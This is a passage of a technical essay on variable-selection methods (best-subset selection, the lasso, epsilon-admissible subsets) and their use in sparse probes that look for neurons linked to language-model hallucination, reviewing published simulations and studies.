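Many fast algorithms for subset selection start with too many predictors and remove the ones with the lowest scores. Zhu, Zhang and Xia (2025), in *Best Subset Selection*, show how a common score can discard a predictor that the best subset contains. Their example has three observations and three predictors:

$$x_1 = (0.2, 0, 0), \quad x_2 = (0, 0.8, 0.1), \quad x_3 = (0, 0.9, 0.1), \quad y = (0.2, 0.85, 0.1)$$

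Here $x_2$ and $x_3$ are near-copies, and only $x_1$ can account for the first entry of $y$. The best pair is $x_1$ and $x_3$, which leaves an error of length 0.0055. Least squares on all three gives coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The score multiplies the absolute value of each coefficient by the length of its column, so the scores are 0.2, 0.403 and 0.453. The algorithm therefore removes $x_1$, which has the lowest score, and keeps the two near-copies. This leaves an error of 0.2, about 36 times that of the best pair.

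Zhu and colleagues call this score a Wald-T statistic, but it leaves out the variance inflation that a textbook t-statistic includes in its standard error. Including it gives near-copies low scores. The three scores become 0.2, 0.0055 and 0.0062, and the algorithm correctly removes $x_2$. The example is therefore an argument against a shortcut in fast algorithms and doesn't apply to significance tests in general.

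The shortcut closely resembles patching, because the square of the uncorrected score is the increase in squared error from setting a predictor's coefficient to zero while holding the others fixed. The square of the corrected score is the increase after refitting the others, as in leave-one-out.

Zhu and colleagues also correct the score for adding predictors. The usual score is the correlation between a candidate column and the current residual $r$, the part of the target that the model doesn't yet explain. If the candidate has a correlation of 0.99 with a column already in the model, this score can be at most 0.14 times the length of the residual, even if the candidate belongs in the best subset. The corrected version is

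$$\frac{(r^\top x_j)^2}{\|x_j - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2}$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the best prediction of $x_j$ from the columns already in the model. Dividing by the unexplained part of the column gives exactly the drop in squared error after refitting. In simulations with 200 predictors, 50 observations and 10 true predictors, this change made a standard forward method find the true set nearly three times as often, at a similar computing cost. Each step is now optimal, but the whole search still isn't. In the earlier example with $y = x_1 + x_2$, the corrected forward method would still start with the noisy measurement $x_3$ and miss the best pair.

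### When the method finds the true predictors

If the data come from a sparse model, correlation makes the true predictors harder to find only when other predictors can imitate them. Guo, Zhu and Fan (2020), in *Best subset selection is robust against design dependence*, define a quantity that measures this, the identifiability margin. Let $S^*$ be the true set and $S$ any other set of the same size. The margin is

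$$\tau = \min_{S \neq S^*} \frac{\text{mean square of the signal that } S \text{ cannot reproduce}}{\text{number of predictors in } S \text{ but not in } S^*}$$

Best-subset selection recovers the true set with high probability if $\tau$ is larger than a constant times $\sigma^2 \log p / n$, where $\sigma^2$ reflects the noise level and $n$ is the number of observations. Guo and colleagues prove that a condition of nearly this form is also necessary, unless the irrelevant predictors are all highly correlated with one another.

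In one example from Guo and colleagues, 2 of 100 predictors have an effect, and the other 98 are unrelated to those two but correlated with one another. As the correlation among the 98 approaches 1, the lower bound they calculate on the margin does not change, whereas an earlier condition requires ever stronger signals. Selection is harder when an irrelevant predictor resembles a true one. Suppose house prices depended only on the surveyor's figure, with a coefficient of 50, and the register's column had a correlation of 0.99 with it. The signal that the register's column cannot reproduce would be $50^2 \times 0.0199$, or about 50 units, compared with 2,500 if the two were unrelated. The analyst would therefore need about 50 times as many houses to identify the right column.

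The lasso needs a different condition, which often fails when best-subset selection succeeds. In the example with $y = x_1 + x_2$, the lasso includes $x_3$ at any penalty that leaves some coefficients nonzero, however large the sample. Moving a little weight from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $x_3$ reduces the sum of the absolute coefficients and barely hurts the fit. This shift does not lower the L0 penalty, so with noise in the target, best-subset selection would find $x_1$ and $x_2$ given a large enough sample.

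The lasso can sometimes identify the correct predictors when the L0 criterion cannot. Guo and colleagues construct four predictors in which the first two and the last two reproduce the target equally well. The L0 criterion cannot distinguish between the pairs because both have size two. The lasso picks the pair with the smaller coefficients, which is correct only if the target came from that pair.

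An approximate solution can also be enough. Guo and colleagues prove that, when the margin is large enough, any set of the right size whose squared error is close enough to the minimum must be the true one. They tested an approximate algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, which repeatedly adds promising predictors, refits, and drops those with small coefficients. On data with 1,000 predictors, of which 50 had an effect, it found far more of the true predictors than the lasso at the same rate of false ones, and its advantage was greatest under strong correlation. But exact recovery is guaranteed only if the number of true predictors is known. If $k$ is too large, the best subset can still contain all the true predictors, but it will also include irrelevant ones.

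### High noise

Early simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues generally favoured best-subset selection over the lasso. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) repeated and extended those simulations. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the results, best-subset selection predicts better than the lasso when the signal is strong relative to the noise, and worse when it is weak.

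Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, give two reasons why best-subset selection can overfit. It searches so many subsets that some will fit the noise well by chance, and it then uses the full least-squares coefficients for the subset it picks. In the extreme case where the target is pure noise, the correct prediction is zero everywhere. The subset that fits the sample best is then the one whose predictions are furthest from zero, so the method picks the worst of all least-squares fits with at most $k$ predictors.

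The search also makes it harder to choose $k$. Common formulas for choosing a model's size penalise each predictor as if the analyst had picked it before seeing the data. Tian and colleagues simulated 180 uncorrelated predictors, 200 observations and a strong signal. Choosing $k$ with one such formula, the corrected Akaike criterion, gave errors 392 per cent above those of the best possible subset size. Adjusting for the amount of searching reduced the excess to 1 per cent.

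Mazumder and colleagues' remedy keeps the limit of $k$ predictors and adds a lasso or ridge term that shrinks their coefficients. They tested it on data with 40 observations and 60 predictors, five of which had an effect, at correlations of 0 and 0.8. With weak signals, the combined method predicted about as well as the better of the lasso and ridge, and generally used fewer predictors than the lasso, whose best models averaged between 11 and 20. With strong signals, the best amount of shrinkage was close to zero, and the method became ordinary best-subset selection. Hazimeh and Mazumder found that a ridge term can help even with little noise. At the strongest signal in a simulation with 2,000 predictors and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, their algorithm recovered the true set every time with a ridge term, but only about 30 per cent of the time without one.

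The choice between a ridge and a lasso term matters for near-duplicates, because ridge, unlike the lasso, favours splitting the weight evenly between copies. In the house-price example, suppose fit is measured by half the mean squared error and the penalty is 50 per predictor. Without a ridge term, the second floor-area column improves the fit by only about 6, so it stays out. With a ridge term of 0.1 times the sum of squared coefficients, adding the column lowers the objective, excluding the per-predictor penalty, by about 99, so it enters the set. It would stay out if a lasso term were used instead.

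## Epsilon-admissible subsets: rejecting sets that a smaller set can replace

*Nonpenalized variable selection in high-dimensional linear model settings via generalized fiducial inference* (Williams and Hannig, 2019) adds the redundancy test that best-subset selection lacks. Its method assigns each set of predictors a probability, which is close to zero if a smaller set gives nearly the same prediction.

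### The test

Let $M$ be a set of $|M|$ predictors with coefficients $\beta_M$, and rescale every column of the data matrix $X$ to length 1. The test is a function $h$ that equals 1 if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|X'(X_M\beta_M - Xb_{min})\|_2^2 \ge \varepsilon$$

and 0 otherwise. Here $X_M$ contains the columns in $M$, $X'$ is the transpose of $X$, and $b_{min}$ is the coefficient vector that makes the left side smallest while using at most $|M|-1$ predictors. The set and its coefficients are epsilon-admissible if $h = 1$.

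Some sets are inadmissible for every positive $\varepsilon$. This happens when a predictor has a coefficient of zero, because dropping it changes nothing, or when one column is an exact linear combination of the others, because the others can reproduce its contribution. A set with more predictors than observations always contains such a column.

The smaller set can include predictors from outside $M$. In the example with $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the noisy measurement $x_3$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, so neither can replace the other. With coefficients of 1, replacing the pair with $x_1$ alone gives a value of 0.625. Replacing it with $x_3$ gives 0.067, so the pair fails the test if $\varepsilon$ is above 0.067.

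### Why the test ignores the data and multiplies by $X'$

The observed target $y$ does not appear in the test, which compares one prediction with another. Williams and Hannig adapted the distance from an earlier method, the Dantzig selector, which compares predictions with the data. That comparison includes noise. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $p$ the number of predictors, then for any fixed $b$

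$$E\|X'(Y - Xb)\|_2^2 = \|X'(X_{M_o}\beta^0_{M_o} - Xb)\|_2^2 + \sigma^2 p$$

where $M_o$ is the true set and $\beta^0_{M_o}$ its true coefficients. With 500 predictors and a noise variance of 1, the noise adds 500 on average, which could easily hide a small difference between two sets. The drawback of leaving out $y$ is that a set can pass the test and still fit the data badly, so the method needs a separate measure of fit.

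Multiplying by $X'$ replaces the difference between the two predictions with its inner product with each column of $X$. Williams and Hannig argue that a small difference may still matter if it correlates strongly with the columns, since the smaller set has then probably missed some predictor's effect. They also point out that rotating the data doesn't change the product, but rotation doesn't change the squared length of the plain difference either.

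Multiplying by $X'$ also reduces the effect of estimation error. Suppose a near-copy has a true coefficient of zero. Its estimated coefficient can still be far from zero because of variance inflation. Half the squared length of the plain difference then averages $\sigma^2/2$, however similar the two columns are. Multiplying by $X'$ lowers this average to about $0.005\sigma^2$ at a correlation of 0.99, so the inflated coefficients of near-copies don't make them look necessary.

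### Two correlated predictors

With only two predictors in the data, the test has a simple formula. If their correlation is $r$ and $c$ is the coefficient with the smaller absolute value, the quantity to compare with $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{c^2(1-r^2)^2}{2(1+r^2)}$$

| Correlation | Coefficients 1 and 1 | Coefficients 10 and -10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

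If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a pair with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 is redundant, but a pair with the same correlation and coefficients of 10 and -10 is not. In the second pair the signal is in the difference between the columns, as it was in the brain recording with the heartbeat channel, and either column alone recovers only 5 per cent of the squared length of the prediction. A rule that discarded one of any two predictors with a correlation above 0.8 would lose nearly all of the signal.

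However, the formula doesn't depend on the signs of the coefficients. Coefficients of 10 and 10 at a correlation of 0.9 also give a value of 1, although one column then recovers 95 per cent of the prediction. The test measures the absolute loss in prediction, so it can give the same value to a pair that is almost entirely replaceable and one that is almost entirely irreplaceable.

The test also rejects weak predictors that don't duplicate any others. With uncorrelated columns, a coefficient of 0.14 gives the same value, 0.01, as the pair with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Coefficient size therefore still matters, although Williams and Hannig describe their approach as not explicitly relying on it, and the approach doesn't rank predictors by size. A predictor is "redundant" here if other predictors carry the same information or if it contributes little.

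### From a test to a probability for each set

The test requires coefficients, which an analyst can only estimate. Williams and Hannig therefore average its result over plausible coefficients and combine that average with the fit to the data. They use generalized fiducial inference, which gives a distribution over unknown parameters without a prior, partly because it was unclear which Bayesian prior would suit the admissibility test. The analyst writes an equation for how the data arise, here $Y = X_M\beta_M + \sigma_M U$ with standard normal noise $U$, and solves it for the parameters. Because the distribution of $U$ is known, this gives a distribution over the parameters for the observed data.

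Multiplying this distribution by $h$ and integrating over the coefficients and the noise level gives the relative probability of a set:

$$r(M|y) \propto \pi^{|M|/2}\ \Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{n-|M|}{2}\right)\ RSS_M^{-(n-|M|-1)/2}\ E(h(\beta_M))$$

$RSS_M$ is the sum of squared errors left after fitting the set by least squares. This factor is larger for sets that fit better, and the effect is strong in large samples. With 500 observations and two predictors, a set with 1 per cent less squared error than another is about 12 times as probable, if nothing else differs.

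The power of $\pi$ and the gamma function $\Gamma$ depend only on the size of the set. Together with the exponent of $RSS_M$, they often favour larger sets. Adding a predictor that does not improve the fit multiplies the first three factors by about $2.5\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. With $\hat\sigma = 1$, this makes the set about 2.5 times as probable. The multiplier also depends on the units of the target. For house prices in thousands of pounds, with $\hat\sigma = 100$, it is about 250.

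The last factor, $E(h(\beta_M))$, has to counteract this. It is the share of plausible coefficient values at which the set passes the test. These values come from a multivariate t distribution centred on the least-squares estimates.

Only the factor $h$ penalises a set for redundancy. The fiducial distribution also contains the square root of the determinant of $X_M'X_M$, which approaches zero as the columns of $X_M$ become collinear. But integrating over the coefficients divides by the same square root, so the two cancel.

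### Choosing epsilon

If $\varepsilon$ is too small, redundant sets pass the test, and if it is too large, the true set fails. Williams and Hannig suggest a default:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Lambda_M\,\hat\sigma_M^2}{9}\,\max(0, B), \qquad B = n^{0.51} + |M|(\log \pi p)^{1.1} - 9p_o$$

If $B$ is negative, $\varepsilon$ is zero. $\Lambda_M$ is the sum, over all $p$ columns, of the share of each column's squared length that the set can reproduce. It equals $|M|$ when all the columns are uncorrelated and rises when the set can also predict columns outside it. $p_o$ is the analyst's guess at the size of the true set, and the software can choose $p_o$ by cross-validation.

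In the house-price data, with 500 houses and $p_o = 2$, the set containing both floor-area columns and age fails because its test quantity is about 31 and $\varepsilon$ is about 44,000. The pair containing the surveyor's column and age passes easily, with a test quantity of about 225,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 35,000. $E(h)$ is almost 0 for the three columns and almost 1 for the pair.

The pair with the register's column and age also passes, and fit then determines how probable each pair is relative to the other. In the sample where least squares gave coefficients of 57 and -7, the surveyor's pair would be roughly five times as probable as the register's. The probabilities therefore show both alternatives, as the Rashomon set does.

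This result depends on the guess for $p_o$, and a guess that is too high can keep the test from rejecting any sets. At $p_o = 4$, $B$ is negative for all of these sets, so the three-column set passes along with the others.

### Computation

Neither $h$ nor its average has a closed form, so the method needs one search inside another. Williams and Hannig's *Supplement to "Nonpenalized variable selection in high-dimensional linear model settings"* (2019) gives the steps.

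The inner search evaluates $h$ with an L0 algorithm adapted from Bertsimas and colleagues. It takes a random draw of the coefficients and removes the smallest one. It then moves the coefficients of all $p$ predictors a step in the direction that brings the two predictions closer, keeps the $|M|-1$ largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. It repeats this update until the distance falls below $\varepsilon$, progress stops or it reaches a step limit.

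A distance below $\varepsilon$ proves that the coefficients are redundant. If the search gets stuck above $\varepsilon$, the algorithm counts them as admissible, even though they may still be redundant. It can therefore err only by keeping redundant sets.

The outer search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each set roughly in proportion to its probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes adding, dropping or swapping a predictor, with equal probability for each type of move. It estimates $E(h)$ for the proposed set from a number of coefficient draws (100 in the main simulations), then accepts or rejects the proposal based on the ratio of the proposed and current sets' estimated probabilities. This variant is called pseudo-marginal because it uses estimated probabilities, and it can be slow to explore the sets when the number of draws is small.

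Coefficient size matters again at this stage, because the walk tends to propose adding predictors that have large coefficients in a simpler analysis, such as a regression on each predictor alone or an elastic net. In an infinitely long run, this preference would not affect the probabilities. But 500 predictors form about $3 \times 10^{150}$ sets, and a run of 15,000 steps can visit at most 15,000 of them, so the walk may never propose a predictor that is useful only in combination with another.

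### The consistency theorem

Williams and Hannig prove that the probability of the true set $M_o$, relative to all sets with at most $n^\alpha$ predictors, converges to 1 as the sample grows:

$$\frac{r(M_o|Y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^\alpha}\sum_{|M|=j} r(M|Y)} \to 1$$

The constant $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and the number of predictors $p$ may grow almost exponentially with $n$. Many methods satisfy only a weaker property, in which the true set beats each rival individually but may still have a tiny probability because there are so many rivals. The theorem has four conditions:

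1. The true set is itself non-redundant. Its test quantity, calculated from the true coefficients, is at least nine times $\varepsilon$.
2. The true set is small, no larger than a power of $\log n$, and every other set of the same size or smaller misses a substantial part of the true signal. This is similar to the identifiability margin of Guo and colleagues.
3. Any set larger than the true one contains a predictor that it can lose with almost no effect on how well it reproduces the true signal. Sets that contain all the true predictors plus others meet this automatically.
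4. $\varepsilon$ grows fast enough with the sample size and the number of predictors to suppress the huge number of larger sets, with an allowance for collinearity.

The method is meant for cases where some of the true predictors are near-copies of others, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find the true predictors in those cases, because the theorem requires the set of true predictors to be non-redundant.

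The proof's constants are also very loose. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Williams and Hannig suggest, $\varepsilon$ has to outgrow a term of about $30\sqrt{n}$, and the default gives $n^{0.51}/162$. For any realistic number of predictors, this is enough only when $n$ exceeds roughly $10^{368}$. Williams and Hannig expect the method to concentrate on the true set in finite samples that meet the conditions, but no real sample could meet them with the default $\varepsilon$, so the evidence for ordinary samples has to come from simulations.

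### Simulation with weak correlation

The main comparison used 100 observations and between 100 and 500 predictors, eight of which had an effect. Their coefficients ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 in absolute value, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. All pairs of predictors had the same correlation, either 0 or 0.25, with 1,000 datasets for each value.

One competitor was the nonlocal prior of Johnson and Rossell, a Bayesian method that rules out any set containing a predictor with a coefficient of zero. It eliminates useless predictors but not redundant ones. The others were the elastic net, SCAD and the spike-and-slab lasso, which are all penalised methods.

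The epsilon-admissible method gave the true set a higher average probability than the nonlocal prior did. It did about as well as the best competitors in prediction error and in how often it selected exactly the right eight predictors. The elastic net and SCAD often found all eight but added false ones. The remaining methods, including the epsilon-admissible one, tended to miss the two weakest predictors and rarely added more than one or two false ones.

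A correlation of 0.25 hardly inflates the variance of coefficients, so this simulation doesn't test the method on the problem that motivated it. Even so, the correlation increased the difference between the method and the nonlocal prior in exact recovery, while their difference in prediction error stayed almost the same. Williams and Hannig interpret this as the method sometimes returning a smaller set than the true one with nearly the same predictions.

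### Simulation with a redundant true set

The other simulation made that effect extreme. It had 30 observations and nine predictors, each with a true coefficient of 1. The first three were independent with variance 1, and the other six were combinations of them plus a little noise:

$$x_4 \approx 0.25x_1, \quad x_5 \approx 0.5x_2, \quad x_6 \approx -0.75x_3$$
$$x_7 \approx x_1 + x_3, \quad x_8 \approx x_2 - x_3, \quad x_9 \approx x_1 + x_2 + x_3$$

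The added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for the noise in the target. The table shows averages over 1,000 datasets for each method's most probable set.

| Measure | Epsilon-admissible subsets | Nonlocal prior |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors selected | 3.476 | 8.997 |
| Prediction error | 1.138 | 1.197 |
| Probability of the selected set | 0.365 | 0.333 |

The smaller sets predicted better on new data although all nine predictors really did affect the target. Substituting the formulas for $x_4$ to $x_9$ gives

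$$y \approx 3.25x_1 + 3.5x_2 + 1.25x_3$$

Using only three predictors raises the unexplained variance from 1 to 1.06. With 30 observations, estimating nine coefficients instead of three adds far more error than that. The standard formula for the prediction error of least squares implies that the full set of nine would predict better than these three with about 110 observations or more.

### A compact substitute for the generating set

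The nonlocal prior almost always returned the nine predictors that generated the data, while the epsilon-admissible method returned three or four that could replace them. Williams and Hannig count the smaller sets as a success. They define a true model as one with the minimal information needed to explain or predict the data, so the nine predictors were not the true model at this sample size.

The definition is reasonable for prediction, but it causes trouble when the aim is to find a mechanism, because a mechanism should also show what would happen if someone changed one of its parts. Suppose $x_1$ rises by one unit and the predictors that depend on it change accordingly. The target rises by 3.25 units, of which 1 comes directly from $x_1$, 0.25 through $x_4$, and 1 each through $x_7$ and $x_9$. The three-predictor model predicts this correctly. If $x_1$ rises by one unit while the other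 predictors stay fixed, the target rises by only 1 unit, but the model still predicts 3.25. If $x_7$ alone rises by one unit, the target again rises by 1, but the model predicts no change.

The substitute may not even contain the predictors from which the others derive. The formula

$$y \approx 1.75x_7 + 2x_8 + 1.5x_9$$

leaves an unexplained variance of about 1.05, slightly less than the model with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. A researcher who read this set as the mechanism would conclude that the first six predictors play no part.

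The selected set also depends on the amount of data. As $n$ grows, the test quantity for a set grows in proportion to $n$, but the default $\varepsilon$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so with enough observations all nine predictors become admissible. Only exact duplicates stay redundant at every sample size. Williams and Hannig say that their definition of a true model differs from the usual one only in finite samples. The number of parts in a mechanism doesn't depend on how many observations a researcher has collected, so this is less reassuring here than it is for a statistician who expects more data.

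Patching a component of a neural network is an isolated change, like raising $x_7$ alone, so a set of components that predicts a behaviour well may leave out components whose patching would alter it. The three-predictor model also depends on refitting, which patching does not involve. Least squares raises the coefficients of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ to make up for the missing six predictors. With those coefficients fixed at 1, the three predictors would explain only 53 per cent of the signal's variance. A version of the test for networks would have to account for the lack of refitting.

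The result in the nine-predictor simulation is a failure if the researcher wants to find every part of the mechanism that has an effect. It is a partial success as a short description of the information the parts carry together, provided the researcher reads the coefficients as describing the whole group.

### Extensions to time series and several targets

*The EAS approach for graphical selection consistency in vector autoregression models* (Williams, Xie and Hannig, 2019) applies the test to several time series at once. A vector autoregression predicts each series from the previous values of all of them. With $p$ series there are $p^2$ possible links, and the method selects a graph, meaning a set of links with nonzero coefficients. Unlike the original test, this version compares a graph only with its own subgraphs, so it can't replace a link with one outside the graph. It also rules out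 graphs that fit suspiciously well and coefficients that would make the series unstable.

When series are highly correlated and data are limited, the paper explicitly redefines the true graph, the target of its search, as a non-redundant part of the graph that generated the data.

With 4 series and 120 time points, the method found exactly the right graph in 81 of 100 datasets, and the lasso in 11. The true graph was non-redundant in 83 of the 100, close to the number of successes. With 30 series and 180 time points, it was never non-redundant. The table gives average results for two arrangements of the true links.

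| True links | Method | Links selected | True links missed | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88, band pattern | Epsilon-admissible | 22 | 75% | 2.02 |
| 88, band pattern | Lasso | 50 | 59% | 2.02 |
| 31, cluster pattern | Epsilon-admissible | 28 | 14% | 1.96 |
| 31, cluster pattern | Lasso | 48 | 4% | 2.01 |

In the band pattern, the method matched the lasso's predictions with fewer than half as many links, but it missed three quarters of the true ones. It included almost no false links in either pattern, so the links it selects are likely to be real, but a missing link is only weak evidence that no true link exists. Williams and colleagues say a link can count as redundant because the series are correlated or because its coefficient is weak, and the simulation doesn't separate these two causes. The lasso also missed a large share of the true links in the band pattern, which suggests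 that many of them were hard to detect.

The method did worse when data were very scarce. With 10 series and 20 time points in the band pattern, its prediction error was 3.29, compared with 2.94 for the lasso. Williams and colleagues provide a check that an analyst can run on real data beforehand, and these datasets failed it. They also applied the method to monthly share prices of eight large companies. In the data for 2007 to 2018, which passed the check, links from the two oil companies, Chevron and Exxon, seldom appeared together, as one would expect if their prices carried much the same information.

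*The EAS approach to variable selection for multivariate response data* (2021) extends the method to regressions with several targets, where each predictor has a group of coefficients that enter or leave the model together. This version drops the multiplication by $X'$ and scales the difference between predictions by the covariance of the errors. It also applies the test once, at the least-squares fit, rather than averaging it over random draws of the coefficients. The stated aim is a parsimonious model, which need not be the true set. One of its theoretical conditions resembles irrepresentability, the requirement that irrelevant predictors not be too easy to reproduce from the relevant ones. The lasso needs such a condition, which the example with $x_3$ violated.

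All three versions of the method are linear. Williams and Hannig thought non-redundancy was general enough to work beyond linear models and hoped to extend it to more complicated settings, but no non-linear version seems to have appeared. The definition would also apply to non-linear models, since it only requires a way to measure the distance between two predictions. The computation is harder to adapt because it uses least squares for the plausible coefficients and a simple formula for the direction that brings two predictions closer.

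## Sparse probes: selecting neurons and features from their activations

Probes are the closest match in a network to the house-price regression. The neurons' activations are the predictors, and the target is a label, such as whether a text is in French. A sparse probe uses a set $S$ of at most $k$ neurons, usually in a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j, \qquad |S| \le k$$

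Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is its weight. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, records the activations of one layer, chooses $S$ and fits weights for only the neurons in $S$. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties needed several neurons. For example, they found three neurons in one layer that each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other phrases.

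### How much the selection method matters

A layer of the largest Pythia model they studied has 16,384 neurons, which form about $10^{29}$ sets of eight. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared several ways to choose the set:

- Mean difference ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the property.
- Mutual information ranks them by how much each neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label.
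- The L1 ranking fits one probe to all the candidate neurons with a lasso penalty, also called an L1 penalty, and ranks them by absolute coefficient.
- Optimal sparse probing searches over whole sets with a solver that can prove its answer optimal.

For every method, they then refitted a logistic regression on the selected neurons. The table gives the average F1 score on new texts. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

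| Method | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

Apart from random choice, the methods never differed by more than about 2 points. The L1 ranking was the worst of the four at one neuron and the best at eight. Both results could arise because the joint fit divides weight among similar neurons. The best single neuron may therefore lose the top place, but at eight neurons the joint fit avoids filling the set with near-copies. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

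The comparison only weakly tests whether searching over sets helps. The solver could choose only among the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, which excludes any neuron that is useful only in combination with others, like the heartbeat channel in the brain recording. The solver also often reached its one-minute limit before proving that a set was optimal, and it needed a strong ridge penalty to run quickly.

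For larger sets, Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding, which fits an elastic-net probe to many neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. This is practical for hundreds of neurons, but in Zhu and colleagues' example with three predictors, a similar rule based on coefficient size discarded the only predictor with unique information and kept two near-copies. The table has no row for adaptive thresholding, so it is unclear how often this happens with real neurons.

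Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a sparse probe may miss important neurons that are redundant in the probing data, and that finding all of them requires repeated pruning.

### The original claims about hallucination neurons

Several recent studies use sparse probes to look for neurons connected with hallucination, meaning fluent but false answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six language models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured a neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it adds to its block's output, divided by the length of the whole output. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false, and named the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

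The H-Neurons made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total in every model, and about 35 of 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B. On new TriviaQA answers, probes on the H-Neurons were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for probes on the same number of random neurons. The H-Neuron probes also did better on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about invented things. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, they were right on 43 per cent of the questions about invented things, compared with 51 per cent for the random-neuron probes.

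Gao and colleagues also made a causal claim, but it concerned compliance more than false answers. They multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The increase was not always steady, and Gao and colleagues concluded that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons was not enough for effective control. They do not describe a control run that scales random neurons, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the network rather than from scaling these particular neurons.

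They wanted a set of neurons that captured the full signal behind hallucination but excluded neurons needed for other abilities. An L1 penalty works against the first aim because it tends to drop neurons that nearly duplicate others. To choose the penalty's strength, they used the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. Neither quantity measures whether two neurons carry the same information.

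### The 2026 re-examination

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with some changes and tested whether the selected neurons were unique. In Gemma 3 4B, the L1 probe selected between 4 and 10 of the 348,160 neurons, depending on the dataset. The table reports detection as AUROC, the probability that a random false answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

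| Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC | Neurons with a partner correlated above 0.7 | Overlap across resamples | Neurons also selected under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 10 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ, biomedical | 8 | 0.974 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open, web questions | 4 | 0.628 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set. To measure stability, Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on five random resamples of the data. The overlap between two selected sets is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either, so an overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share six or seven neurons. They also replaced the L1 penalty with the L2 penalty used in ridge regression and took the same number of top-ranked neurons. Only 0 to 25 per cent of the original selection reappeared,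 as one would expect if ridge divided the weight among correlated neurons.

These results are good evidence that other neurons could replace the selected ones, though not always completely. The highest correlation was 0.973, which makes that pair nearly copies, but two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so many of the partners may be only partial substitutes. It would also help to know how many unselected neurons have such partners, because if most do, the correlations are a general property of the model rather than specific to hallucination neurons.

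Results across datasets also indicate that different neurons can carry much the same signal. The sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ without retraining. The selection did show some stability, since the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce.

The intervention supports a causal role less strongly than Cavus and colleagues suggest. When they set the activations of nine selected neurons to zero, the model's accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions, measured over five random seeds, fell from 0.496 to 0.472. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers caused more than half of that drop, lowering accuracy to 0.482. The remaining difference is one percentage point, or about five questions. The significance test they report compares suppressing the selected neurons with leaving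 the model intact, not with suppressing random neurons.

In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, suppressing the selected neurons also lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477, although suppression should have raised it if those neurons caused hallucination. Accuracy was 0.467 with their activations doubled and 0.504 with random neurons. Cavus and colleagues interpret the results as confirming causal control, but acknowledge that they did not rule out damage to the model's general abilities.

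### Random neurons can detect hallucination too

If many neurons carry a signal, a large enough random set should detect it almost as well as a selected one. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested this with four models on medical questions, using the layer where detection worked best. Selected neurons did clearly better only in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets matched them by about 300. In BioMistral 7B, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.769 for the whole layer, presumably because a probe with thousands of inputs overfits.

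*NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports a similar pattern when comparing selected neurons with random neurons from the same layers. Selection helped most in very small sets, and the paper describes the selected neurons as efficient coordinates, not the only carriers of the information. The original H-Neurons study compared very small sets, so the large advantage it found over random neurons is consistent with this.

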